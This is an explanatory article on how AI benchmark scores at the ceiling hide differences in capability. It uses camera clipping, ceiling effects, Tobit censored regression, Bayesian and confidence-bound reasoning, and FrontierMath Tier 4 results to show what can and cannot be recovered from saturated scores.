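# Saturated AI benchmarks: what a score at the ceiling hides, and what can be recovered

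## What is a saturated benchmark, and how does it resemble a clipped signal?

A benchmark is a standard test for artificial intelligence (AI) models, made up of items (single questions or tasks) and a rule for marking them. The score is usually the percentage of items that a model gets right. Developers publish scores when they release a model, and outsiders use them to compare models and follow progress. A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so close to the maximum that luck could account for the differences between them. Models may keep improving after that point, but their scores can barely rise.

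One benchmark that saturated quickly is FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model receives one problem and may reason at length and run Python code, using up to one million tokens (the fragments of words in which models read and write). It must then submit a short Python function that returns the answer. A correct answer earns one point and a wrong or missing answer earns none, so the model gets no credit for a good idea it failed to finish and no extra credit for an elegant solution.

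People who read such a score usually want to know the model's capability, meaning how good it is at mathematics. Nobody observes capability directly, so researchers infer it from scores. That inference depends on how scores and capability are related.

### From capability to score

The response curve gives the expected score for each level of capability. Engineers call this a transfer function. The score is an expected value because a model's performance varies from run to run. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems in each of Epoch's two runs, but not the same six.

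Epoch AI describes the typical response curve as S-shaped. If a model's capability is far below the benchmark's difficulty, it scores about what blind guessing would, which is 0% on most tests and 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test. As capability approaches the benchmark's difficulty, the score starts to climb, more steeply on some benchmarks than others. When capability is far above the difficulty, the curve is flat again, at or near 100%. Only the middle of the curve is very useful for comparing models, and models improve so fast that they do not stay there long.

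Recent results show all three stretches at once. The table gives four models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on Terminal-Bench Science, a set of scientific tasks done at a computer's command line. Both columns come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its model of that name. The last column comes from Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which introduced a test of 68 mathematics problems that no one had solved as of August 2026.

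| Model | GPQA Diamond | Terminal-Bench Science | FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | 64.6% | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | 22.4% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.7% | 52.6% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6% | 21.4% | 0% |

The four models score within 3.4 points of each other on GPQA Diamond but spread over 43 points on Terminal-Bench Science. Claude Fable 5.1 beats its predecessor by about one point on GPQA Diamond and scores more than twice as high on Terminal-Bench Science. Three of the four models are also indistinguishable on the Erdős problems, because that test is too hard for them. The tests require different skills, so the table does not prove that GPQA Diamond hides a 43-point gap in scientific knowledge. It does show that one can conclude little from near-equal scores at either end of a scale.

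### Clipping

Measuring instruments have the same problem, and a digital camera is a familiar case. Each pixel on the sensor collects electric charge as light falls on it, and the camera converts the charge into a number. In an ordinary 8-bit image the numbers run from 0 to 255. Up to a certain brightness, more light gives a larger number. Beyond it the number stays at 255 however much light arrives. With light measured in suitable units, the rule is:

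output = min(light, 255)

A photograph taken towards the sun therefore often has a flat white patch. The sun, the glare around it and the edge of a bright cloud all have the value 255, although the sun is many thousands of times brighter than the cloud. Engineers call it clipping when every input above a limit gives the same maximum output. The name suits sound recordings especially well, because when a sound is too loud for the recorder, the peaks of its wave look cut off.

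The parts of the camera and the benchmark correspond as follows.

| Camera | Benchmark |
|---|---|
| Light falling on a pixel (input) | Capability of a model |
| Number stored in the image (output) | Score |
| Curve that relates light to number | Response curve |
| 255, the largest number available | Ceiling, usually 100% |
| White patch where everything is 255 | Strong models with scores at or near the ceiling |
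| Black corner where everything is 0 | Weak models with scores at the floor |

The comparison is inexact in two ways. Under the simple rule above, a camera's readings stop abruptly at 255, whereas a benchmark with an S-shaped response curve approaches its maximum gradually, so a little information may survive near the top. A photographer who doubts the picture can also measure the brightness separately with a light meter, but no such instrument exists for capability. Anyone checking a suspicious score has to rely on other tests or on what the model does in actual work, which raise measurement problems of their own.

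### Ceilings and floors before AI

Psychologists, teachers and survey researchers dealt with this problem long before anyone tested a language model. They call it a ceiling effect when many people score at or near the maximum, so the test no longer separates them. If half of a class gets full marks in an exam, the teacher can still use it to decide who passes, but not to rank those students. Survey designers sometimes create a ceiling on purpose. A questionnaire whose top income bracket is "$100,000 or more" puts a dentist and a billionaire in the same group, and the designers may accept that because people are more willing to tick a broad bracket than to state an exact income.

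Ceilings can also mislead researchers about causes. Suppose a school teaches fractions to some of its pupils in a new way, then gives all of them an easy test. If the pupils who had the new lessons average 98% and the others 97%, the new lessons look almost useless, although a harder test might have shown a large benefit.

When scores from several tests are added together, a ceiling on one test can reverse a ranking. Suppose an intelligence test has three parts, each marked out of 20. Anna gets 20 in arithmetic and 11 in each of the other parts, for a total of 42. Ben gets 15 in every part and beats her with 45. But Anna could not score above 20 in arithmetic. With harder questions and a longer scale, she might have scored 28 in that part, for a total of 50.

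At the opposite end of the scale is the floor, the lowest score, where all models too weak for the test look alike. Most models currently score at the floor on FrontierMath Erdős. Epoch gave each of five models one attempt per problem with a budget of $300. Four solved nothing, and GPT-6 Astra solved two problems. No one would conclude from the four zeros that those models are equally good at mathematics, but people readily draw that conclusion when four models all score 95%.

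A benchmark's nominal ceiling is the highest score that the scale allows, usually 100%. Its effective ceiling is the highest score that a fully capable model could get honestly, which is often lower because benchmarks contain broken items and wrong answer keys. On a test of 100 questions with five wrong answer keys, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%. Even carefully made tests have such faults. Epoch, for example, had to repair FrontierMath in June 2026. A score of 95% can therefore mean either that a model still has room to improve or that it has reached the effective ceiling and lost points only to the test's mistakes.

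### FrontierMath Tier 4, from launch to saturation

Epoch built FrontierMath because older mathematics benchmarks, such as GSM8K and MATH, had become saturated by 2024 and no longer separated the leading models well. It recruited more than 60 mathematicians to write new problems and kept the problems unpublished. The leading models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. When models improved, Epoch added a harder level, Tier 4. Most of the problem writers for Tier 4 were professors and postdoctoral researchers, who each spent some weeks on a small piece of research and condensed it into one question whose answer a program can check. This history appears in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). Epoch once wrote on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some of them for decades.

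Tier 4 opened on 11 July 2025 with 50 problems. Epoch published two and kept 48 for testing. 量子位 reported a best score of about 5% at launch. A few days later, Wolf (2025) reported 6.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*. Either figure amounts to two or three correct answers. Most other leading models scored 0%, so Tier 4 was then in the position that FrontierMath Erdős is in now.

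GPT-5 Pro then raised the record to 13% by solving six problems. Epoch AI's results page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 19%. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 problems, or 31%, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%, according to its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. After the June 2026 repair, the tier had 43 problems, 41 of them private. On this version, OpenAI reports 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and, in September 2026, 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which matches 40 correct answers out of 41. The whole rise took 14 months.

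Some of the climb came from changes to the test. In November 2025 Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens per problem, after noticing that they were running out more often. GPT-5.2 Pro's record came from a manual run on the ChatGPT website, after technical trouble with Epoch's usual software. Part of the jump from 38% to 83% may also come from repaired problems, since a correct solution earns no point when the official answer is wrong.

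A more serious worry is that OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 original private problems, with their solutions. If that access had inflated the scores of OpenAI's models, they should have done better on those 28 problems than on the 20 that Epoch withheld. But GPT-5.2 Pro solved 10 of the 20 withheld problems and only 5 of the other 28, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the withheld problems and 25% of the others. The samples are small, but these results make it hard to attribute the rise in scores to leaked answers.

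GPT-6 Astra solved the only Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before. 量子位 reported that Epoch then declared the tier saturated. The problem's author, the mathematician Jay Pantone, said that AI models had previously looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was fairly close to his own. The score cannot reflect that difference, because a correct answer earns one point however the model found it.

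Epoch based its verdict on cumulative results across models and runs, which now included at least one solution to every problem. Epoch tracks this count alongside single-run scores because once one model has solved a problem, later models will probably solve it reliably. The two numbers can differ widely. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports that, in October 2025, the best single run on FrontierMath had solved 29% of the problems, while all models together had solved 57%.

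Tier 4 also meets, or nearly meets, the statistical definition of saturation. The next-best models in OpenAI's table, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, both score 87.8%, which matches 36 correct answers out of 41. If two models were equally good, a gap of four or more problems would still appear by chance about one time in five (by Fisher's exact test, a standard calculation for small counts). 量子位 reports 90.2% for Claude Fable 5, a difference of one problem.

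OpenAI also uses the word, writing in its announcement that Astra "saturates" Tier 4, ARC-AGI-3 (a test of how well models cope with unfamiliar environments), and ExploitBench (a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks). OpenAI presents this as an achievement, and it is one, but it also means that these tests can register hardly any further improvement, however much better the next model is than Astra.

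In mathematics, Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 and 3% on the Erdős problems. Between those two levels of difficulty is a wide range of ability that neither test measures well. A model could improve a great deal within that range without changing either score by more than a few points. What does a score at the maximum leave unknown about a model, and what other evidence can supply it?

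## Why can a score at the maximum not be turned back into a capability?

A perfect score shows that a model has at least the capability that the test demands. It leaves open how much more the model has, and no calculation on the score can fill the gap. The reason is easiest to see with a simplified response curve, on which the score rises in step with capability and then stops dead. If x is a model's capability, c is the highest capability the test can register and y is the score, then

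y = min(x, c)

This rule is a hard clip, like the camera's. Real response curves flatten more gradually and real scores vary by chance, but leaving out both complications helps at first.

Suppose the maximum score c is 100. A model that scores 83 must have a capability of 83, because no other capability gives that score, and the same reasoning works for every score below 100. But a score of 100 could come from a capability of 100, 104 or 5,000. A function can be inverted only where each output comes from exactly one input, so the hard clip can be inverted only below c.

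How badly this damages a comparison depends on how many of the compared models are at the ceiling.

| Models compared | Scores | Scored gap | Possible true gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both below the ceiling | 90 and 70 | 20 | exactly 20 |
| One at the ceiling | 100 and 90 | 10 | 10 or more |
| Both at the ceiling | 100 and 100 | 0 | any size, in either direction |

With one model at the ceiling, it is still clear which is better. With both there, even the order is lost.

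Rescaling scores at the maximum cannot recover the capability behind them. Researchers often replace a percentage with its logarithm, its log-odds or its percentile among all models tested. Each of these uses only the scores, so two equal scores remain equal. Log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones) stretch the top of the scale, which can make differences just below the ceiling easier to see. The step from 98% to 99% is about 18 times as large in log-odds as the step from 50% to 51%. But at 100% there are no wrong answers, so the log-odds are infinite for every model.

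A common fix is to add half an answer to the counts of right and wrong answers before taking the ratio. A perfect score then has log-odds of 4.6 on 50 questions and 6.9 on 500. The second number is larger only because the test was longer. Two models with perfect scores on the same test still get the same number.

### What a Bayesian can and cannot add

Statisticians call an observation censored when they know only that the true value lies beyond some limit. Amemiya (1982), in *Tobit Models*, mentions medical studies in which a patient is still alive at the last observation date. If that date comes six years after treatment, the researcher knows that the patient survived at least six years. Dropping this patient from the data would waste information, and recording a survival time of exactly six years would be false.

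A score of 100 is likewise a censored observation, meaning "100 or more". A Bayesian statistician would combine it with a prior, which is a probability distribution that describes what the statistician believed about the model's capability before the test. The evidence enters through the likelihood, the probability of getting this score if the model had a given capability. Under the hard clip, a model with a capability below 100 never scores 100, and a model with a capability of 100 or more always does. The likelihood is therefore 0 below the ceiling and 1 everywhere above it. The statistician's new distribution is

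new density at x = old density at x ÷ old probability of lying above c, for x above c

and zero below c. Greene (2010), in *Limited Dependent Variables*, a textbook chapter on such data, notes that this step only scales up the remaining part of the curve so that its total probability is one again. The shape above c stays as it was. If the statistician thought a capability of 110 five times as likely as one of 130 before the test, the ratio is still five to one after a perfect score.

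Suppose two statisticians both expect a model's capability to be about 90 and describe their uncertainty with a normal distribution (a bell curve). One is fairly sure and uses a standard deviation of 10, and the other is less sure and uses 20. The model then scores 100.

| | Standard deviation 10 | Standard deviation 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, before the test, of reaching the ceiling | 16% | 31% |
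| Average estimate of capability after the score of 100 | 105 | 113 |
| Probability, after the score, that capability is above 120 | 0.9% | 22% |

The two see the same score and reason correctly, yet one thinks a capability above 120 is about 25 times as probable as the other does. They disagree about the region above 100 only because they started with different beliefs. Running the test again would not settle the disagreement, because a second score of 100 would rule out nothing new. If the score had been 83, they would have agreed completely.

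### Tobin's censored regression

In 1958 the economist James Tobin published a now well-known statistical method for censored data, which recovers quite a lot when there are many observations. Enami and Mullahy (2008), in *Tobit at Fifty*, count his article among the most important in the methodological history of health economics, one of many fields that adopted the method.

Tobin studied how household spending on durable goods depends on a household's circumstances. Amemiya explains that this was difficult because several households had spent nothing. Spending cannot fall below zero, so the data had a floor. The zeros bias a straight line fitted to all the points. Fitting the line only to households that bought something also produces bias, because those households are not a fair sample.

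Tobin's solution was to assume that every household has an underlying inclination to spend, which can be negative. The inclination follows a straight line in the household's characteristics, plus a chance element with a normal distribution. If the inclination is positive, the household spends that amount, and otherwise it spends nothing. Tobin then looked for the line and the amount of chance variation that made the observed data most probable. Turned round to fit a ceiling, the quantity to maximise is

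likelihood = (product of the densities at all scores below c) × (product of the probabilities of lying above c, one for each score at c)

The formula uses the exact amount for a household with positive spending, but only the probability of being at or below zero for a household with zero spending. Amemiya points out that the hidden inclination itself never enters the formula. The method therefore treats a family that nearly bought a car the same as one that would never buy one, if their recorded characteristics are the same.

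Tobin applied the model to 735 nonfarm households, using the age of the household head and the ratio of the household's liquid assets to its income. Economists now call the model Tobit because it resembles an older method called probit.

Greene shows what such a model can recover with an example about an arena. The arena has 20,000 seats and sells out a quarter of its events. Average attendance, sell-outs included, is 18,000. Nobody counts the people who wanted a ticket and could not get one, so demand is censored at 20,000. Assume that demand follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If a quarter of the distribution lies above 20,000, then 20,000 must be 0.675 standard deviations above the mean, which gives one equation:

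20,000 = μ + 0.675σ

The average of a normal distribution cut off at that point is μ − 0.424σ, so average attendance gives another:

18,000 = 0.25 × 20,000 + 0.75 × (μ − 0.424σ)

Two facts about ticket sales give an estimated average demand of 18,362, with a standard deviation of 2,426, even though nobody had observed the demand itself.

Slopes can also be recovered. Greene proves that if a true value rises with some factor at a certain rate, the expected recorded value rises at that rate multiplied by the probability that the observation is not censored. For example, if models trained with a certain amount of computing power have a 40% chance of hitting a test's ceiling, extra computing power raises their expected score only 60% as fast as it raises their capability. Any study of how scores grow with computing power that ignores this will understate the growth in capability.

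The correction can be large. In Greene's sample of 2,798 wives, only 46% had done paid work during the year. An ordinary straight-line fit estimated the effect of having small children at 353 fewer hours of work, while the Tobit estimate of the effect on the underlying inclination to work was 824 fewer hours. Dividing the ordinary estimate by the uncensored share, 0.46, gives 767. This shortcut often comes close to the Tobit estimate, but Amemiya cautions against relying on it because its proof assumes that the explanatory variables are normally distributed.

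### What the method leaves out

None of this recovers the value of a single censored case. Under the arena model, average demand for a sold-out event is about 21,400, and that estimate is the same whether 50 people were turned away or 10,000. Facts about the event, such as the performer's fame, could improve the estimate, but the improvement would come from those facts and from uncensored events with similar performers.

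Given scores for 200 models, 30 of them at the ceiling, a Tobit regression could estimate how capability rises with training compute across the whole group. For one of the 30, it could predict capability from that model's compute. But two models with the same compute would get the same prediction, even if one had a much better training method, and people look at benchmark scores largely to find such differences.

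The averages and slopes depend on an assumption about the unobserved part of the distribution. In the arena example, average attendance at events that did not sell out was 17,333. If demand for the sold-out events averaged 21,400, overall average demand was about 18,400. If a few stars were popular enough to raise the sold-out average to 30,000, the overall average was 20,500. The ticket records would be identical in both cases. A researcher can check whether attendance below 20,000 fits the lower part of a bell curve, but can only assume that demand above 20,000 fits the upper part.

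Medians are safer than averages here. If three of nine models are at the ceiling, the median is the fifth model's score, which is uncensored, so it stays correct however strong the top three are.

A Tobit model also assumes that the factors that bring a case to the limit are the same ones that matter beyond it, and that they act in the same direction. In Greene's counterexample, older buildings may be more likely to catch fire, but a fire in a newer building may destroy more value. The basic Tobit model cannot represent age raising the chance of a loss while lowering its size. Similarly, practice with a benchmark's question format might raise an AI model's score to 100% without improving its performance on harder problems.

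Censoring differs from truncation, in which cases beyond the limit are missing. Greene gives the example of an income survey. The data are censored if the survey reports every income below the poverty line as though it were at the line, and truncated if it leaves those households out, in which case a reader may not even know how many there were. A results table that lists saturated models at 100% is censored, and it becomes truncated if its editor deletes those models because their scores are no longer interesting.

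The distinction changes Greene's estimate of average demand, which would rise from 18,362 to 18,772 if the arena's average attendance of 18,000 covered only the events that did not sell out. A second example starts with a magazine-style statistic from 1987 that American households with incomes of at least $100,000 averaged $142,000 and made up 2% of all households. Assuming that the logarithm of income is normally distributed, Greene deduces an average income of $25,554 for all households, close to the official figure of about $25,000. If the assumed distribution has the right shape, even a badly truncated sample can give a good population average, but not the income of any particular household outside the sample.

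### The lower bound that survives

A perfect score does justify a lower bound. Under the hard clip the bound is simply c. On a real test with a limited number of items, luck matters as well, since a model that fails now and then may happen to get through without a mistake. Suppose that a model answers a proportion p of all questions of a certain kind correctly, and that its successes on different items are independent. Its chance of getting n items right in a row is p multiplied by itself n times. Setting that chance to 5% gives the usual one-sided 95% lower bound on the success rate:

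lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

| Items, all answered correctly | Lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 74.1% |
| 50 | 94.2% |
| 100 | 97.0% |
| 500 | 99.4% |
| 3,000 | 99.9% |

A model with a true success rate of 94.2% would get a perfect score on 50 items about one time in twenty, and a model with a lower rate would do so less often. That makes 94.2% the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the true rate after a perfect score. For tests of more than about 30 items, this bound is approximately 1 − 3/n, where n is the number of items.

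A longer test therefore gives a better estimate only of a model's reliability on questions of the same difficulty. Five thousand easy sums can show that a model almost never gets easy sums wrong, but they provide no evidence about whether it can prove a theorem.

Even reliability is hard to estimate from a perfect score on a short test. A model that succeeds 99.5% of the time has a 78% chance of a perfect score on 50 items, and one that succeeds 99.99% of the time has a 99.5% chance. Both will probably score 100%, but a company that runs the task a million times a day would see about 5,000 daily failures with the first model and about 100 with the second.

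The calculation also depends on the questions being independent. If 500 questions consist of 50 templates with ten sets of numbers each, a model that can solve a template will probably solve all ten versions. The test then provides little more evidence than 50 separate questions would, so the bound should be closer to 94.2% than to 99.4%.

Knowing only that someone is beyond a test's limit can still be informative. In *How Do Test Scores at the Floor and Ceiling Affect Value-Added Estimates?*, Resch and Isenberg (2014) found that pupils in a large urban school district who scored at the floor in one year scored at or near the bottom, on average, in other years, so the floor scores had correctly marked them as weak pupils. Similarly, an employer who needs a model for a routine task may only need to know that it scores at the ceiling.

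### How a ceiling distorts trends

A ceiling can also mislead people who use benchmarks to judge how fast AI is improving and who is ahead. In a hypothetical example, two laboratories each release one model a year. Lab A's models have capabilities of 70, 90, 110 and 130, and Lab B's have 50, 70, 90 and 110. The test has a hard ceiling at 100.

| Year | A: capability | B: capability | True gap | A: score | B: score | Scored gap |
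|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 50 | 20 | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| 2 | 90 | 70 | 20 | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| 3 | 110 | 90 | 20 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| 4 | 130 | 110 | 20 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Both labs improve by 20 every year, and A's lead never changes. But because scores stop at the ceiling, someone who sees only the scores would wrongly conclude that lab A slowed down in year 3 and stopped in year 4, while lab B caught up. For the same reason, the average score rises by 20, then 15, then 5, which wrongly suggests that the whole industry is slowing down.

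When the leading model reaches a benchmark's ceiling, its score stops rising even if the model keeps improving, while a weaker model's score can still rise. The two therefore appear to converge even if the true gap between them is constant or growing. Real convergence also happens, and the scores alone can't distinguish the two cases.

It would be just as wrong to conclude that a flat line hides steady or accelerating progress. Lab A's scores of 70, 90, 100 and 100 fit all of these histories:

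| Lab A's capability | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 70 | 90 | 110 | 130 |
| Slowing progress | 70 | 90 | 101 | 103 |
| Accelerating progress | 70 | 90 | 130 | 210 |

Someone who says that progress has continued unseen is assuming the first or third row, while someone who says that it has stopped is assuming something like the second. The scores rule out only some histories: Lab A must have gained at least 10 in year 3 to score 100, and its year 4 model cannot have fallen below 100. Choosing between the rows requires other evidence, such as results from a harder test. The gain of 20 between the first two years is a reason to expect similar gains later, but it was already a reason before the scores levelled off.

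Education researchers have tested how much ceilings distort a similar comparison. Value-added estimates measure a teacher's effectiveness by how much pupils' test scores rise compared with what their earlier scores predict. A teacher whose pupils already score near the maximum might look ineffective because those scores have little room to rise. In *Value Added to What?* (2010), Cory Koedel and Julian Betts imposed artificial ceilings of different severity on pupils' scores and recalculated the estimates. The estimates hardly changed over a wide range of severity, but they changed significantly when the ceiling was about as low as in a minimum-competency test, which most pupils are supposed to pass.

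That result suggests that a ceiling doesn't always do as much damage as in the two-lab example, where it makes the scores useless within two years. An estimate that averages over many pupils can still be accurate if most of them score below the maximum. Comparisons of leading AI models lack this protection and resemble the minimum-competency case, because they involve only a handful of models, all scoring near the maximum.

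### Effects that depend on the scale

The apparent convergence of labs A and B is what statisticians call an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor (the year) depends on another (the lab). The psychologist Geoffrey Loftus (1978) showed in *On interpretation of interactions* that a change of scale can produce or remove many interactions. He considers a memory experiment in which people try to recall something after 5 or 20 seconds, under two conditions. Recall is better in the first condition at both times, and the gap is larger at 20 seconds.

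A researcher would probably draw three conclusions from this: people remember better in the first condition, memory fades with time, and it fades faster in the second condition. Loftus accepts the first two as long as better memory always means more correct answers. The third also requires knowing the shape of the curve that relates the quality of the stored information to the probability of recalling it. Loftus draws four possible curves through the same data. Memory fades faster in the second condition under two of them, equally fast in both conditions under another, and faster in the first condition under the last.

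An interaction remains after every such change only if the order reverses. If lab B scored below lab A in year 1 and above it in year 4, no increasing rescaling could undo the reversal. If the lines only move closer together, some rescaling can usually make them parallel. Loftus also found that if the response curve flattens towards the top, the only uninterpretable pattern is lines that converge at high scores. A benchmark produces this pattern when competitors reach similar scores near the maximum.

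In a closing note, Loftus excludes probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 from the argument. On all the curves considered, more memory always gives at least slightly more recall, so recall scores keep the order of the underlying memory values. A hard ceiling removes this order, so the scores may not even show which of two conditions is better.

Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, returned to the subject 33 years later and found that most experimental psychologists did not know about it. They describe ceilings and floors as one form of a deeper problem that can also arise in the middle of a scale. In a standard model of quick decisions, for example, a person who responds in 300 milliseconds processes information much more efficiently than one who needs 350. The difference in efficiency between 600 and 650 milliseconds is far smaller,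 although both gaps are 50 milliseconds and neither is near the limits of what the clock can measure.

Wagenmakers and colleagues illustrate the principle with an example from Loftus. On a 100-kilometre trip, going from 40 to 50 kilometres an hour saves 30 minutes, while going from 60 to 70 saves about 14. Whether the two increases are equal depends on whether they are measured in speed or in time saved.

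### Capability has no natural unit

The two-lab example assumed that a capability of 110 exceeds 90 by as much as 90 exceeds 70. Such a statement has a clear meaning for length or weight. An extra kilogram is the same amount anywhere on the scale, and a balance can confirm it. Nobody has an equivalent check for mathematical ability. A student who scores 60% on an exam is probably better at mathematics than one who scores 40%, but it makes little sense to call the first student 50% better, or to say that the gap in ability between them equals the gap between students who score 40% and 20%.

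A benchmark percentage has a unit, the share of items answered correctly, but that share depends on which items the designers chose. Adding 50 easy questions to a test brings strong models' scores closer together, while adding 50 that only the best of them can answer spreads the scores out, even though the models themselves haven't changed.

Without a unit for capability, even whether lab A's lead is steady depends on the scale. Squaring the capability values or taking their logarithms keeps every model in the same order but changes the gaps between them.

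| Year | Gap as first written | Gap in squares | Gap in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2,400 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 20 | 3,200 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 20 | 4,000 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 20 | 4,800 | 0.17 |

Lab A's lead is constant, growing or shrinking, depending on the column. If nothing outside the numbers makes one column correct, there is no fact about whether progress is steady or accelerating. Scales that combine many benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, get their unit from the statistical assumptions used to combine the benchmarks.

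Sometimes the score itself is what people care about. If a firm uses a model to read invoices and pays someone to fix each error, a rise from 98% to 99% halves the cost of corrections, while a rise from 50% to 51% reduces it by a fiftieth. Money is a natural unit for the firm, but it measures the model's value only on invoices of that kind, not what the model could do with a harder job.

The lag between two labs can be measured in time, without a unit of capability. Lab B's models reach 70 and 90 exactly one year after lab A's, and squaring the scores, taking their logarithms or rescaling them in any other way that keeps their order doesn't change this. The scores also show that lab A first reached 100 in year 3 and lab B in year 4. Once both labs are at the ceiling, lab B may still be a year behind or may have overtaken lab A, and the test can no longer show which.

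## What changes if the curve flattens gradually instead of stopping dead?

Real response curves flatten gradually at the top, which the hard clip leaves out. An S-shaped curve approaches its maximum without reaching it, so a stronger model always has a slightly higher expected score than a weaker one. Each expected score then corresponds to exactly one level of capability, which can in principle be calculated from the score. If so, saturation would destroy no information, and the comparison with an overexposed photograph would not hold.

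Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the S-curve its usual form:

score = sigmoid(a(C − D)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope a sets how quickly the score rises around that point, and it is large when the benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard. Ho and colleagues chose this curve mainly because it is simple. They assumed that scores rise roughly linearly with capability until a test becomes too easy, then level off smoothly. They also note that scores plotted against time or computing power tend to look like an S.

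| a(C − D) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% | 98.2% | 99.3% | 99.8% |

The first unit of capability in the table adds 23 points to the score and the sixth adds less than half a point. Solving the equation for C gives the inverse, where s is the score as a fraction and the logarithm is the log-odds of the previous section:

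C = D + (1/a) × ln(s ÷ (1 − s))

The objection is mathematically correct, but the formula requires the expected score, and evaluators have only one or a few observed scores from a limited set of questions. Near the top, a tiny error in the observed score becomes a large error in the capability estimate.

### How the conversion magnifies noise

The steepness of the S-curve at any point is a·s(1 − s). If an observed score differs from the expected one by a small amount of noise, the resulting error in capability is approximately

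error in capability = noise in the score ÷ (a·s(1 − s))

The quantity s(1 − s) is 0.25 at a score of 50%, 0.0475 at 95% and 0.0099 at 99%. It shrinks as the curve flattens, and dividing by a smaller number makes the error larger. How fast the error grows also depends on whether the noise changes as the score rises.

| Expected score | Error in capability if the noise is constant | Error in capability if the noise is binomial |
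|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 95% | 5.3 times as large | 2.3 times as large |
| 99% | 25 times as large | 5.0 times as large |

Binomial noise is the random variation in a score that comes from answering a limited number of independent questions, like the variation in the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. For a score s on n questions, its standard deviation is √(s(1 − s)/n). It shrinks as s approaches 1, because a model that almost never fails gets nearly the same score each time. It is the right measure of how much a model's score would change if the test-makers drew new questions of the same difficulty.

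Constant noise is a reasonable assumption for errors that don't depend on how good the model is, such as an unreliable grader's mistakes or differences between laboratories in what they accept as a correct answer. Most published scores also contain errors that do depend on it, so the growth in error usually lies between the two columns. That growth is substantial even in the column where it is smaller.

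### Reading capability off FrontierMath Tier 4

Ihle and Bynke, in *A benchmark is a sensor*, estimated this uncertainty for actual benchmarks. They used Epoch AI's public code to relate each benchmark to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that Epoch AI fits to many benchmarks at once, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. They estimated a benchmark's noise from the gaps between real scores and the fitted curve, then divided it by the curve's slope to get the uncertainty in ECI. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a score of 50% implied an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% implied 176, give or take 4.

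The error at 95% is 5.3 times the error at 50% because Ihle and Bynke assumed constant noise. They warn readers to take the curves with "a huge grain of salt" and say that the assumption works poorly near the ends of the curve, where scores tend to scatter less. With binomial noise for 48 questions, the same curve would give errors of about 1.4 at 50% and 3.2 at 95%. The estimate at 95% would be slightly better than they say, and the one at 50% considerably worse.

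Ihle and Bynke assigned their two scores to "GPT 5.6" and "GPT 6", which were hypothetical models when the post came out on 8 May 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July and GPT-6 Astra later. Epoch AI published a repaired version of FrontierMath on 12 June, so the post's curve describes the old Tier 4.

The error is lopsided, although "give or take 4" suggests it is symmetric. The two published estimates imply a slope a of about 0.2 per ECI point and noise of about 3.8 percentage points. Subtracting that noise from 95% lowers the ECI estimate by three points, to 173, while adding it raises the estimate by seven, to 183. Adding it twice gives a score above 100%, which no capability on the curve can produce, so the estimate has no upper limit at that level of confidence.

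Astra's real result allows a test of the method. Its 97.6% on Tier 4 corresponds to an ECI of about 180 on Ihle and Bynke's curve, with an error of about 8 points under constant noise and 5 under binomial noise. Epoch's estimates, which draw on all of Astra's benchmark results, are much lower. Lee reports 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By November the figure was 169, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

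Saturation probably doesn't explain the whole gap of 11 to 14 points, because GPT-5.6 Sol shows a similar discrepancy lower down the curve. Its 83.0% on the repaired test converts to about 169, while Epoch AI's estimate from all benchmarks is 161. The curve is still fairly steep at 83%, so noise should account for only a point or two of that difference. The curve itself had probably moved. Models could now earn points on problems whose official answers had been wrong, and OpenAI may have run its models under more generous conditions than Epoch did.

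Shifting the curve to fit Sol converts Astra's score to about 172 instead of 180, close to the 170 that Lee gives for Astra on mathematics benchmarks alone. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the estimate has an error of 5 to 8 points. It would also have agreed with any score from 164 (Claude Fable 5.1 in Lee's comparison) to 174 (Claude Fable 5.2, the highest ECI that Bogaart and colleagues report).

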